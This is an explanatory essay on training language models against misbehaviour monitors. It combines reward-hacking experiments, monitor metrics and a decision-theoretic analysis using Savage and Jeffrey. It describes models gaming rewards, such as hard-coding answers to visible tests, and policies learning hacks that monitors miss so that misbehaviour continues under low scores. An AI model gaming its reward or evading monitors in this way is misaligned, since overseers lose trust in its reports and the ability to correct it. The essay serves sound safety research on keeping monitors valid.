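# Training AI models against their own monitors: when a safeguard changes what it measures

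## Monitors, and the two ways to use them

Companies that develop large language models check them with monitors, which are automated tools that score a model's reasoning, internal activity or output for misbehaviour. A monitor might be a second language model that reads the answers and looks for dishonesty, or a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network as it produces text.

Developers can use a monitor's scores only to observe a model, or they can feed the scores into training so that the model gets a lower reward whenever the monitor flags something. Researchers call the second use training against the monitor. It is appealing because developers want to reduce misbehaviour, not just count it. The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty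 or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) write that training against a lie detector might make a model truthful, or it might make the model's lies harder to detect.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training loop for language models. It starts with a model that can already write fluent text. This model is called the policy because it acts as a rule for producing responses. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each response it writes is sampled from those probabilities. The training software takes a prompt from a dataset, the policy writes one or more responses, and a reward function gives each response a score. A program can score code by running tests, while conversation is usually scored by a second model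 trained on human preferences. An update then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

Even small studies score a large number of responses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or about 100,000 scored responses in total. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same prompt. If eight programs answer one prompt, and two pass the tests and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43), so the passing programs get about +1.7 and the failing ones about −0.6.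 The update then makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely, regardless of how the passing programs passed the tests.

Reward hacking means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. Such flaws are common because a reward only partly specifies the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, whether it is a hack or a real solution.

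In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) gave a model short programming problems with one visible test each and rewarded it for passing that test. They also ran a few hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, to check the programs. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers and the visible test checks that the inputs 3 and 7 give 7, a program that always returns 7 earns full reward without solving the task. After 120 training steps without a monitor, 98.4% of the model's sampled responses passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test, and none passed every hidden test.

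Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking, because a genuine attempt can have a bug. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point explicitly. Zhou and Tao had people review the 126 suspect responses from their unmonitored run. The reviewers attributed 82% to hard-coded answers, and the remaining 18% were not classified further.

### What monitors read

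Many monitors are judges, language models that read and score another model's text. Wong and colleagues gave their judge a description of the training environment and a general explanation of reward hacking, but did not mention the particular loophole. The judge returned a score from 0 to 10. Some judges read the final output but not the reasoning. The one in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for instance, read only the prompt and the answer.

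Other judges read the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this text is unusually informative because models that exploit a flaw in their reward often write out the plan in plain words. They also warn that training directly on the text may make it less informative.

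A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the network's layers produce as the model processes each token (a word or a piece of one). Cundy and Gleave used one of the simplest kinds of probe, a logistic regression on the middle layer's activations at the last token of the response. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They learned the weights from a small set of responses, 5% of the data, whose honesty they already knew. A probe can also work while the model is still writing. The one in *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses activations that a coding model computes anyway, so it can score an unfinished program without running a language model a second time. To use a probe, a developer needs access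 to the network's internals, and the score comes with no explanation.

The simplest monitors are classifiers of a model's outputs. Jiang and colleagues compared their probe with several of these, including a logistic regression on 22 features of the finished code and tests. Such a classifier takes very little compute, but it can detect only what its features capture.

### How good a monitor is

For example, a monitor might review 100 responses, of which 20 are hacks and 80 are honest, and flag 16 of the hacks and 4 of the honest responses. Its true positive rate is 80% (16 of 20), and its false positive rate is 5% (4 of 80). Four in five of its flags are correct, but that share depends on how common hacking is. With 10 hacks among 1,000 responses, the same monitor would flag 8 hacks and about 50 honest responses, so most of its flags would be wrong.

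Most monitors give a graded score, so the developer has to choose a threshold above which a response is flagged. Lowering it catches more hacks but also flags more innocent responses. Cundy and Gleave moved their lie detector's threshold so that the false positive rate rose from 0 to 25%, which raised the true positive rate from about 35% to 99.8%. Wong and colleagues set their probe's standard threshold at a 5% false positive rate.

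AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. If two hacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and three honest responses score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the hack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each programming problem and average the results, so that a monitor can't do well just by recognising which problems are likely to lead to cheating.

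A monitor can have a high AUROC for one target and still miss behaviour that developers want to discourage. For example, a developer would not want a coding agent to delete a failing test, even if the agent still fails another test and gains nothing. Jiang and colleagues found that monitors trained to recognise successful exploits had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99 for that task on problems where the model could edit the tests. The same monitors scored only 0.13 to 0.65 for attempted shortcuts, with the low end far worse than chance. Training on all attempts, successful or not, raised the AUROC for attempts to between 0.96 and 1.00.

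All these numbers describe a monitor's performance on a fixed set of responses. Zhou and Tao ran such a check before they used any monitor in training. On 256 stored responses, a probe scored 0.775 and passed, while a judge scored 0.505 and failed. Passing shows that the monitor works on the model that wrote the responses. Reinforcement learning then changes that model, so the monitor may no longer be valid, meaning that its score may no longer track the behaviour it is meant to detect.

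### Holding a monitor out, and training against it

With a held-out monitor, the scores never enter the training signal. They go to people or to systems around the model. Korbak and colleagues say the usual responses to a flag are to block the output, substitute a safer action, or examine the case more closely. A developer who finds reward hacking this way can also repair the reward and train again. But Korbak and colleagues note that developers who use a chain-of-thought monitor to find and patch flaws, run after run, may end up selecting for reasoning in which the monitor finds less to flag. That pressure is presumably much weaker than an update at every training step, but it makes "held out" a matter of degree over a long enough series of models.

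Once the scores go into training, they also move the policy. They can do so by several routes.

- A penalty is an amount taken from the reward when the monitor flags a response. The policy then trains on *R* − *λm*, where *R* is the task reward, *m* the monitor's score and *λ* the weight of the penalty. Wong and colleagues tested penalties that grow with the score and penalties of a fixed size above a threshold.
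- Screening drops flagged responses from the training data without penalising them. It resembles rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as generating many responses, keeping the best and fine-tuning the model on those. A hack that the monitor flags teaches the policy nothing, while a hack that it misses keeps its full reward.
- Altered preference labels work one step further back. Much training relies on pairs of responses with a label for the better one. Cundy and Gleave let their detector influence those labels, so that a lie usually lost to the truthful answer if the detector caught it and usually won if the detector missed it. The detector had no other part in training.
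- A gradient through a probe is the most direct route. A probe's score is a smooth function of the activations, so the developer can add it to the quantity that training minimises and compute exactly which changes to the network would lower it. A penalty carries less information, since it only marks which of the sampled responses scored badly. Zhou and Tao applied their probe by both routes at once.

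A simple calculation shows why a penalty can either fail or work. Suppose that a hack always earns a reward of *R*, that an honest attempt earns *R* with probability *p*, and that every flag subtracts *λ* from the reward. If the monitor has true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, a hack earns *R* − *λt* on average and an honest attempt earns *pR* − *λf*. The honest attempt has the higher average reward only when *λ*(*t* − *f*) is larger than (1 − *p*)*R*. Using the earlier monitor (*t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05), let *R* = 1 and *p* = 0.2, which is roughly the rate at which Wong and colleagues' model solved their standard coding problems before training. At *λ* = 1, the hack earns 0.20 and the honest attempt 0.15, so the policy still learns to hack. At *λ* = 2, the hack earns −0.60 and the honest attempt 0.10, so the penalty works.

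But *t* depends on both the monitor and the policy. If the policy shifts towards hacks that the monitor catches only 30% of the time, at *λ* = 2 a hack earns 0.40 and training reinforces it again. This is evasion, a learned change that lowers the monitor's accuracy while the misbehaviour continues. A heavier penalty deters hacking more strongly for a given *t*, but it also increases what the policy gains when *t* falls.

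Two features of the training set-up affect how easily the policy can make such a shift. The first is KL regularisation, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It subtracts *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, from the training objective. The coefficient *β* sets the trade-off between reward and closeness (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025). Developers adopted this penalty partly to prevent reward hacking, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave it out.

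The other feature is where the responses come from. On-policy training, such as GRPO, updates the policy on responses it has just generated, while off-policy training uses responses that already exist. A common off-policy example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of labelled pairs. An on-policy run can produce a kind of response that is not in the dataset and that the monitor misses, and the reward will then reinforce it.

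### The developer's choice as a decision

Decision theory describes a choice by its acts, its states and its outcomes. An act is an option open to the decision-maker, here a way of using the monitor. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the act, fixes the outcome. Much simplified, the developer faces this table:

| Act | The monitor is valid after training | The monitor is not valid after training |
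|---|---|---|
| Hold the monitor out | Hacking may develop, and the scores reveal it | Hacking may develop, and the scores mislead the people who read them |
| Train against the monitor | Hacking falls, and the scores confirm it | The scores are low, and the hacking continues |

Suppose the developer concludes from tests before training that the monitor has a 90% chance of being valid afterwards. Under the standard theory of such choices, set out by the statistician Leonard Savage in the 1950s, the developer would use 90% in both rows, because the theory assumes that choosing an act doesn't change the probabilities of the states. That may be about right for the upper row. In the lower row, however, the policy earns more reward if the monitor stops working. If training against the monitor lowers the probability to 50%, then validity is an act-dependent state, meaning its probability changes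 with the act chosen, and using 90% overrates the lower row. Before comparing the rows, the developer therefore has to estimate how much, if at all, training against this monitor would change the probability that it stays valid.

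## Savage's assumption that acts do not change the states

### States, consequences and acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) considers a person who must choose while uncertain about some object, which he calls the world. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice, and he calls the outcomes consequences. In his main example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten.

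| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage defines an act as a function *f* that assigns a consequence *f*(*s*) to each state *s*. In the theory, breaking the egg into the bowl is just the first row of the table, and two acts with identical rows are the same act. An act therefore determines the consequence in each state, but the definition gives it no influence over which state is actual.

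Savage's scheme can describe more complicated decisions than the omelet example. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage splits each state in two, one for each answer, which makes four states. He also counts a whole plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong, as a single act. A developer could likewise treat "train against the monitor, check it with hidden tests every 50 steps, and stop if it fails" as one act. Savage calls a table with two acts and two states a small world, a simplified problem cut out of a much larger one. He admits that he can't give general rules for choosing small worlds and thinks the choice may be a matter of judgment and experience.

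The theory also makes no formal reference to time. Savage's examples of things a person might be uncertain about include the noon temperature in Chicago on every day until the year 4000. A state can therefore describe the future, and the notation allows a developer to list "the monitor is valid after training" as a state. However, the sixth egg is already good or rotten when the cook picks it up, while the monitor's validity after training is not yet settled when the developer chooses.

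### Expected utility

To rank acts, the theory needs two more ingredients. A utility function *u* gives each consequence a number for how much the person values it, and a probability function *p* gives each state a number for how likely the person thinks it is. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* sets out Savage's rule, which in the notation used here is

EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

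where the sum runs over all the states. A rational person prefers the act with the highest total.

Suppose the cook values the six-egg omelet at 6, no omelet at 0, the six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash at 5.5, and the five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash at 4.5. If the egg has a 95% chance of being good, the bowl has an expected utility of 5.7 and the saucer 5.45, so the cook should use the bowl. If the chance is 80%, the bowl has an expected utility of 4.8 and the saucer 5.3, so the cook should use the saucer.

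In each comparison the cook has to use the same probability for both rows, because *p*(*s*) has no index for the act. This is harmless for eggs, since using a saucer doesn't make an egg any fresher.

### Dominance

One act dominates another if it has a better consequence in every state. Under Savage's formula, a dominant act always wins. The difference between the expected utilities of *f* and *g* is

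Σ *p*(*s*) · [*u*(*f*(*s*)) − *u*(*g*(*s*))],

and if every bracket is positive, the sum is positive whatever the probabilities are. This makes dominance very convenient: a person who finds a dominant act can choose it without estimating any probabilities at all.

Savage motivates a closely related idea, the sure-thing principle, with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other principle of choice beyond logic that people accept so readily, except perhaps the assumption that preferences form a consistent ranking.

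The businessman's reasoning works because his purchase won't swing the election. *Decision Theory* gives an example in which the same reasoning fails. A student assigns passing an exam a value of 18 if they study and 20 if they don't, because studying takes effort. Failing has a value of −5 if they study and −3 if they don't. Whether the student passes or fails, not studying is 2 points better, so by dominance the student shouldn't study. But studying raises the chance of passing. If it raises that chance from 30% to 80%, studying has an expected value of 13.4 and not studying has one of 3.9.

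In the derivation above, the brackets can be collected under a single *p*(*s*) only if both acts share it. If they don't, the difference between the two expected utilities has a second part:

Σ *p*<sub>*f*</sub>(*s*) · [*u*(*f*(*s*)) − *u*(*g*(*s*))] + Σ [*p*<sub>*f*</sub>(*s*) − *p*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*)] · *u*(*g*(*s*)).

Here *p*<sub>*f*</sub> and *p*<sub>*g*</sub> are the probabilities of the states under *f* and *g*. Dominance guarantees that the first sum is positive but doesn't constrain the second, which measures how much better or worse off the person would be under *g* if the states had the probabilities that *f* gives them. When *f* makes bad states more likely, the second sum can be negative enough to reverse the ranking.

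Decision theorists usually treat this assumption as a limit on where Savage's theory applies. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote in 1999 that the framework "makes sense only when" the probabilities of the states do not depend on what the person chooses. It also quotes the economist Peter Wakker, whose 2010 textbook requires that the decision-maker have no influence on whether the events occur.

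Baccelli thinks this restriction is real but narrower than it sounds. His example is a manager who bets on whether her employee will get a promotion she controls. An offer of $100 if the promotion happens gives her a reason to promote the employee, and an offer of $100 if it doesn't gives her a reason to refuse, so an observer can't describe her bets with one fixed probability of promotion. But Baccelli shows that, in a simple case, the observer can describe them within Savage's framework by supposing that she judges each bet by the most favourable probabilities she can bring about. This preserves the framework as a way to describe someone's choices, but it doesn't justify using one shared probability to advise a developer who is still deciding what to do.

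### Jeffrey's counterexample

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a standard counterexample to dominance in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). A nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, and it knows that its rival will do the same as it does. War is worse if both sides have the weapons, and peace is also better without them, because of the risk of accidents. As *Decision Theory* presents the example, the utilities are:

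| Act | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns. If the chance of war were the same either way, the expected value of disarming would therefore be 50 higher, however likely war was.

An advocate of deterrence denies that war is equally likely whether both nations arm or disarm. Suppose this person thinks the chance of war is 10% if both arm and 80% if both disarm. Arming then has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30, so arming is better even though disarming dominates it.

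The example proves that comparing the acts column by column can't refute someone who believes in deterrence, but it doesn't prove that deterrence works. With these utilities, arming is the better choice only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who thinks that arming lowers it from 40% to 10% should therefore still disarm, even though they believe that the states depend on the acts. Jeffrey's own remedy was to weight each outcome by the probability of the state given the act.

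### The monitor decision in numbers

A developer's choice about a monitor can have the same structure. The following utilities are invented:

| Act | The monitor is valid after training | The monitor is not valid after training |
|---|---|---|
| Train against the monitor | 100 | 10 |
| Hold the monitor out | 80 | 0 |

If the monitor stays valid, holding it out is worth less than training against it, because the developer still has to repair the reward and train again. If it doesn't, both results are poor, but the table still gives training a small advantage, on the assumption that it removed some hacks before the monitor stopped working. One could argue that holding the monitor out should have the advantage in this case, since a developer who trusts a falsely low score might release a worse model. But the example is more instructive if the table favours training in both cases.

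If the developer assigns a 90% chance of validity to both acts, training is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, and holding out is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, a difference of 19. A different shared probability would change the size of the difference, but training would still be worth more because it dominates.

Now suppose training against the monitor cuts the chance that the monitor stays valid to 40%, while holding it out leaves the chance at 90%. Training is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, and holding out is still worth 72, so holding out is better by 26. A developer who used 90% for both acts would have chosen training, believing it was worth 91, about twice its real value.

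Training is better in each state and worse overall because the states have different weights under the two choices. In the monitor table, the columns have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 if the developer trains and 0.9 and 0.1 if the developer holds out. Similarly, one hospital can have a better survival rate than another among both mild and severe cases and still lose a larger share of its patients, because a larger share of them are severe cases. The comparison within each group is correct, but the groups have different weights in the two hospitals' totals.

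The two-part formula separates the effects. If the chance of validity were 40% under both acts, training would be worth 46 and holding out 32, an advantage of 14 for training. But choosing training lowers the chance from 90% to 40%, which reduces the value by 72 − 32 = 40, using the payoffs in the held-out row. Training is therefore worth 26 less than holding out (14 − 40 = −26).

The size of the drop matters here, as it does for deterrence. If training cut the chance only to 80%, training would be worth 82 and would still beat holding out, so the two acts must be equally good at some chance between 40% and 80%. A developer therefore can't settle the choice just by showing that training affects the monitor. The example doesn't refute Savage's theory. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* notes that the theory gives the right answers with a suitable choice of states outside the causal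 influence of the acts, and "valid after training" is not such a state because training affects it.

### State-dependent utility is a different problem

State-dependent utility, a second difficulty often raised in discussions of Savage, is easy to confuse with act-dependent probability. It arises when the value of a consequence varies with the state. In Baccelli's example of health insurance, a person's attitude to financial risk may depend on whether they are healthy or ill. In the formula, *u*(*f*(*s*)) becomes *u*(*f*(*s*), *s*), while *p*(*s*) does not change.

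*State-Dependent Utilities* makes a similar point with two currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another. If a dollar is worth the same to someone in both states, then 100 yen is worth a dollar in the first state and half a dollar in the second. A fixed amount of dollars and a fixed amount of yen therefore can't both have the same value across the states.

The harm from an undetected hack might depend on whether hospitals or hobbyists use the model. If the developer's use of the monitor doesn't affect who the customers are, this is state-dependent utility without act-dependent probability. The developer can handle it by including the customer in the consequence, so that "an undetected hack in a hospital" and "an undetected hack in a hobby project" have separate values. Dominance also still holds. If one act is better than another in both the hospital and hobbyist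 states, it has higher expected utility, because the same probabilities apply to both acts. Adding detail to the consequences doesn't help when training changes the monitor's chance of staying valid, because the error is in *p*.

In the monitor table, training is worth 100 in one column, where the hacking falls, and 10 in the other, where it continues. Because these outcomes differ, the difference in value is not by itself a sign of state-dependent utility.

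One reason for the confusion is that expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so a change in one can look like a change in the other. The first calculation used a 90% chance of validity for both acts. Suppose a second developer thinks the chance is only 50%, but values everything in the "valid" column 1.8 times as much and everything in the other column a fifth as much. For this developer, training is worth 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 2 = 91, and holding out is worth 0.5 × 144 + 0.5 × 0 = 72. These are the same values as in the first calculation, even though the two developers hold very different beliefs about the monitor. Baccelli argues more generally that once utility may depend on the state, a person's bets no longer reveal a unique set of probabilities.

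This is a serious problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from behaviour, but less serious for a developer, who already knows what it values. The developer mainly needs to know how likely the monitor is to stay valid under each act, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

### How training changes the monitor's validity

The developer's choice affects the monitor's validity by changing the policy's rewards. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one prompt, and each flag lowers the reward by 2 points.

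| Programs | Reward when the monitor is in training | Reward when the monitor is held out |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest solutions | 1 | 1 |
| Two honest failures | 0 | 0 |
| Three hacks that the monitor flags | −1 | 1 |
| One hack that the monitor misses | 1 | 1 |

With the monitor in training, the average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.87. GRPO therefore gives each honest solution an advantage of about +1.15, each flagged hack about −1.15 and each failure 0. The missed hack also gets about +1.15, because it earns the same reward as an honest solution. The update makes the honest solutions and the missed hack more likely and the flagged hacks less likely.

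A small preference of this kind can add up quickly. Suppose that at first 50% of a policy's responses are hacks that the monitor flags and 2% are hacks that it misses, so the monitor's true positive rate is 96%. If each update makes flagged hacks 10% rarer and missed hacks 10% more common, then after 20 updates about 6% of responses are flagged hacks and 13% are missed ones. Total hacking has fallen from 52% to about 20%, but the true positive rate has fallen to 31%, and a developer who relies on the flags would estimate that only 6% of responses are hacks. These rates won't stay constant in real training, but the calculation shows that a penalty can reduce misbehaviour while making the monitor less reliable.

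With the monitor held out, all four hacks earn 1, whether or not the monitor would have flagged them. GRPO gives every hack and every honest solution an advantage of about +0.58. Hacking may well become more common, but the reward doesn't favour missed hacks over flagged ones, so the updates don't push the model towards responses that the monitor gets wrong. The monitor can still lose accuracy as the model changes for other reasons, so the chance of validity in the held-out row needn't be 100%, or even match the figure from tests before training.

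Training against a monitor doesn't always teach the policy to evade it. If the policy never happens to produce a hack that the monitor misses, the updates can't reinforce one, and honest solutions can take over instead. A developer can therefore tell from the reward's design whether training favors such hacks, but not how much their probability will change.

Validity could also be correlated with the developer's choice without depending on it causally. Perhaps developers in a hurry are more likely both to build weak monitors and to train against them. A survey of past projects would then find more invalid monitors among those used in training, even if training had done no damage. In that case, holding a given monitor out of training wouldn't make it more valid. Jeffrey later remarked, in *Decision*, that notions of causal influence play no role in his 1965 book, so his theory needs a further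 argument to distinguish this case from one in which training does the damage.

An experimenter can separate the two by starting several training runs from the same model with the same monitor, and including the monitor's scores in the reward for only some of them. A hurried developer can't explain a difference between those runs. The experimenter also needs another way to identify misbehaviour, such as hidden tests or human review, because a low monitor score could mean either that the hacking has stopped or that the monitor now misses it.

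## Theories in which the choice changes the state

### Jeffrey's rule and causal decision theory

Jeffrey's remedy for states that depend on acts was to drop the single probability *p*(*s*) and use *P*(*s* | *A*), the probability of state *s* given that the person performs act *A*. His rule values an act at

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *A*) · *u*(*A*, *s*),

where *u*(*A*, *s*) is the utility of what *A* leads to in state *s*. In the monitor example, where training lowers the chance of a valid monitor from 90% to 40%, the rule gives 46 for training and 72 for holding out. Savage's formula is the special case in which every act has the same *P*(*s* | *A*).

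A conditional probability reflects what an act indicates about the state, but an act can be evidence of a state without helping to cause it. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed a different weight, the probability that *s* would hold if the person did *A*. This is the basis of causal decision theory, which Joyce's 1999 book later grounded in axioms about preference. If training itself damages the monitor, the two probabilities are equal. In the example, 40% of monitors used in training stay valid, and a given monitor would also have a 40% chance of staying valid if the developer trained against it, so both theories give 46 and 72.

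The theories disagree when the choice is a symptom of the state but does not change it. Suppose training does not affect the monitor, but some models already misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Users of those models complain, and the complaints make developers more likely to train against the monitor. A developer checks the records of past projects and finds that the monitor was valid in 40% of those that trained against it and 90% of those that held it out. Half of the projects trained against the monitor, so it was valid in 65% of projects overall.

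Under Jeffrey's rule, the values are again 46 for training and 72 for holding out, so the developer should hold the monitor out. Under causal decision theory, the developer should use 65% for both acts, because neither act affects the monitor. Training then has a value of 68.5 and holding out 52, so the developer should train. Causal decision theory seems right here, because holding the monitor out wouldn't improve a model that was already bad and would only spare the developer bad news. The dominance argument is also sound again, because the act no longer changes the state.

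Defenders of Jeffrey's rule have a good reply, known as the tickle defence. The developer presumably knows about the complaints. If the monitor is valid in 30% of the projects with complaints, whatever those developers chose, then a developer who has had complaints should use 30% in both rows. Both theories then favour training, by 37 to 24. The theories disagree only if the developer can't observe whatever links the choice to the state.

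### States that describe how the monitor would respond

Causal decision theory keeps the states and changes the formula. It is also possible to keep Savage's formula and change the states. Training can affect whether the monitor is valid afterwards, but it can't affect how the monitor would respond to training and how it would respond to being left out. Those responses can serve as states:

| Act | Valid either way (0.4) | Valid only if held out (0.5) | Never valid (0.1) |
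|---|---|---|---|
| Train against the monitor | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold the monitor out | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Each column now has a single probability that applies to both rows, as Savage requires. Training has an expected value of 40 + 5 + 1 = 46, and holding out has one of 32 + 40 + 0 = 72. Training no longer dominates, because it scores 70 points lower than holding out in the middle column. The original table hid this column by splitting it between two headings, with the monitor counted as "not valid" in the row for training and as "valid" in the row for holding out.

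The drawback is that the developer must have beliefs about what would have happened. Savage's cook can find out which state was actual by breaking the egg. A developer who trains against a monitor and finds that it has failed can rule out the first column, but can't tell whether the monitor would have kept working if it had been left out of training. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a developer can copy the model and train one copy against the monitor and the other without it. However, two runs from the same weights sample different responses, so the second run shows only approximately what would have happened in the first if the developer had chosen differently.

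The ranking doesn't depend on the full pattern of responses, which nobody can observe. The table leaves out a fourth response, in which the monitor is valid only if the developer trains against it. If this response has a probability of 0.1, the other columns must have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0 to keep the overall chances of validity at 40% and 90%. Training is then worth 30 + 6 + 10 = 46, and holding out is worth 24 + 48 = 72, exactly as before. Each total depends only on how often the monitor is valid under that act, which controlled runs can measure. The full pattern would matter only to a developer who also cared about the outcome of the act not taken, for example out of regret.

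The table also grows quickly, because each added act doubles the number of response patterns. Two acts allow four patterns, and five acts (holding the monitor out, a penalty, screening, altered preference labels and a gradient through a probe) allow 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. Estimating one chance of validity per act and using the causal formula is easier in practice and gives the same totals.

### Moral hazard

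In insurance, economists call the problem of act-dependent states moral hazard. In Baccelli's example, an insurer that offers very generous compensation for house fires may make its customers careless, and some may even burn down their own houses. The insurer based its price on the old probability of a fire, but selling the policy changes that probability. Decision theorists use the term for any case in which people can influence the events they bet on.

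The economist Jacques Drèze began the formal study of such cases in 1961. As Karni (2008) explains in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Drèze allowed for people who strictly prefer to learn the result of a lottery before the state becomes known. Hearing early helps only people who can influence the state, such as a manager who learns that her bet on a promotion now pays more and can still act on the news.

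Drèze left open how people exert their influence. Karni includes their actions in the theory and replaces Savage's states with "effects". An effect determines what a bet pays, and its probability can depend on the action. People can also make an observation before they choose. For instance, a woman can take a test for a genetic mutation that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and then decide whether to have her ovaries removed. The surgery changes her chance of developing cancer but not whether she carries the mutation. A developer who tests a monitor on stored responses is in a similar position. Later training may change the monitor's validity but can't change the test result. Karni's theory lets the developer hold a separate probability of validity for each combination of test result and action.

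Baccelli's question is what an observer could learn from the bets alone, without seeing the actions. He assumes that influencing the events costs the person nothing. The person then values a bet *f* at

*v*(*f*) = max<sub>*π* ∈ Π</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[*u*(*f*)],

where Π is the set of probability assignments that they can bring about and E<sub>*π*</sub> is the expected value under one of them. For each bet, in other words, the person arranges the most favourable probabilities within reach.

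This behaviour can break the sure-thing principle. The payoffs below are from Baccelli's example, in which the manager again controls her employee's promotion. A fair coin represents an event that she can't influence.

| Bet | Heads, promotion | Heads, no promotion | Tails, promotion | Tails, no promotion | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 45 (promote) |
| B | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 (refuse) |
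| C | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 (refuse) |
| D | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 75 (refuse) |

A and B differ only if the coin lands heads, and on heads C has the same payoff as A, and D the same as B. By the sure-thing principle, the manager, who prefers A to B, should also prefer C to D, but she prefers D. The payoffs on tails matter to her because she has to make a single decision about the promotion that applies whether the coin lands heads or tails.

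Baccelli's formula is the mirror image of the max-min rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989 for people who are unsure of the probabilities:

*w*(*f*) = min<sub>*π* ∈ Π</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[*u*(*f*)].

Here Π contains the probability assignments that the person can't rule out. The person judges each bet by the assignment under which it does worst, and takes the bet whose worst case is best. The two formulas lead to opposite attitudes towards hedging. Suppose one bet pays 100 if the promotion happens and nothing otherwise, and another pays the reverse. The manager values each at 100, so she prefers either one to a hedge that pays 50 whether or not the promotion happens. Someone who knows nothing about the promotion and follows the max-min rule values each bet at 0 and the hedge at 50. Baccelli obtains axioms for his own formula by taking an existing set of axioms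 for the max-min rule within Savage's framework and reversing the one about hedging.

Baccelli concludes that moral hazard and Savage's framework need not conflict. One can accept this along with the views of Joyce and Wakker, which it seems to contradict, because Baccelli is only describing choices, and even for that he has to give up Savage's single probability function. Joyce and Wakker are mainly concerned with what a person ought to choose.

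Joyce and Wakker's view is the more useful of the two for a developer. The manager's bet is separate from her influence, since placing a bet doesn't promote anyone. Training against a monitor, however, is both the choice being evaluated and what changes the state, so the developer has no separate hidden action to maximize over. The result also depends on the manager losing no utility by using her influence. In an appendix, Baccelli supposes that making the promotion certain lowers her utility by 20 units, and that making it only somewhat likely lowers it proportionally less. If a win gives her 100 units and a loss gives none, she prefers betting on the promotion, with an expected utility of 80, to betting on the coin, with 50. If a win gives 50 and a loss gives 40, she prefers the coin, with 45, to the promotion, with 40. Her bets therefore don't consistently show which event she considers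 more likely.

### When the optimiser moves the state

Baccelli's maximum suits someone who moves the state to their own advantage. In training, the developer chooses the reward, but the optimiser then changes the policy, possibly to the developer's disadvantage. Baccelli mentions that the max-min rule can be interpreted as the best strategy in a game where nature can shift the probabilities against the player. Neither he nor Karni applies the minimum to a trained policy, so what follows extrapolates from their work.

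Suppose the developer thinks that the chance of a valid monitor is between 20% and 80% after training against it, and between 85% and 95% after holding it out. If the states describe the monitor's responses, one set of probability assignments can express both ranges, as the max-min rule requires. On the payoffs used so far, training is worth between 28 and 82, and holding out is worth between 68 and 76. A developer who follows the max-min rule would therefore hold the monitor out, because the worst case is 68 rather than 28, while one who chose by the best case would train against it.

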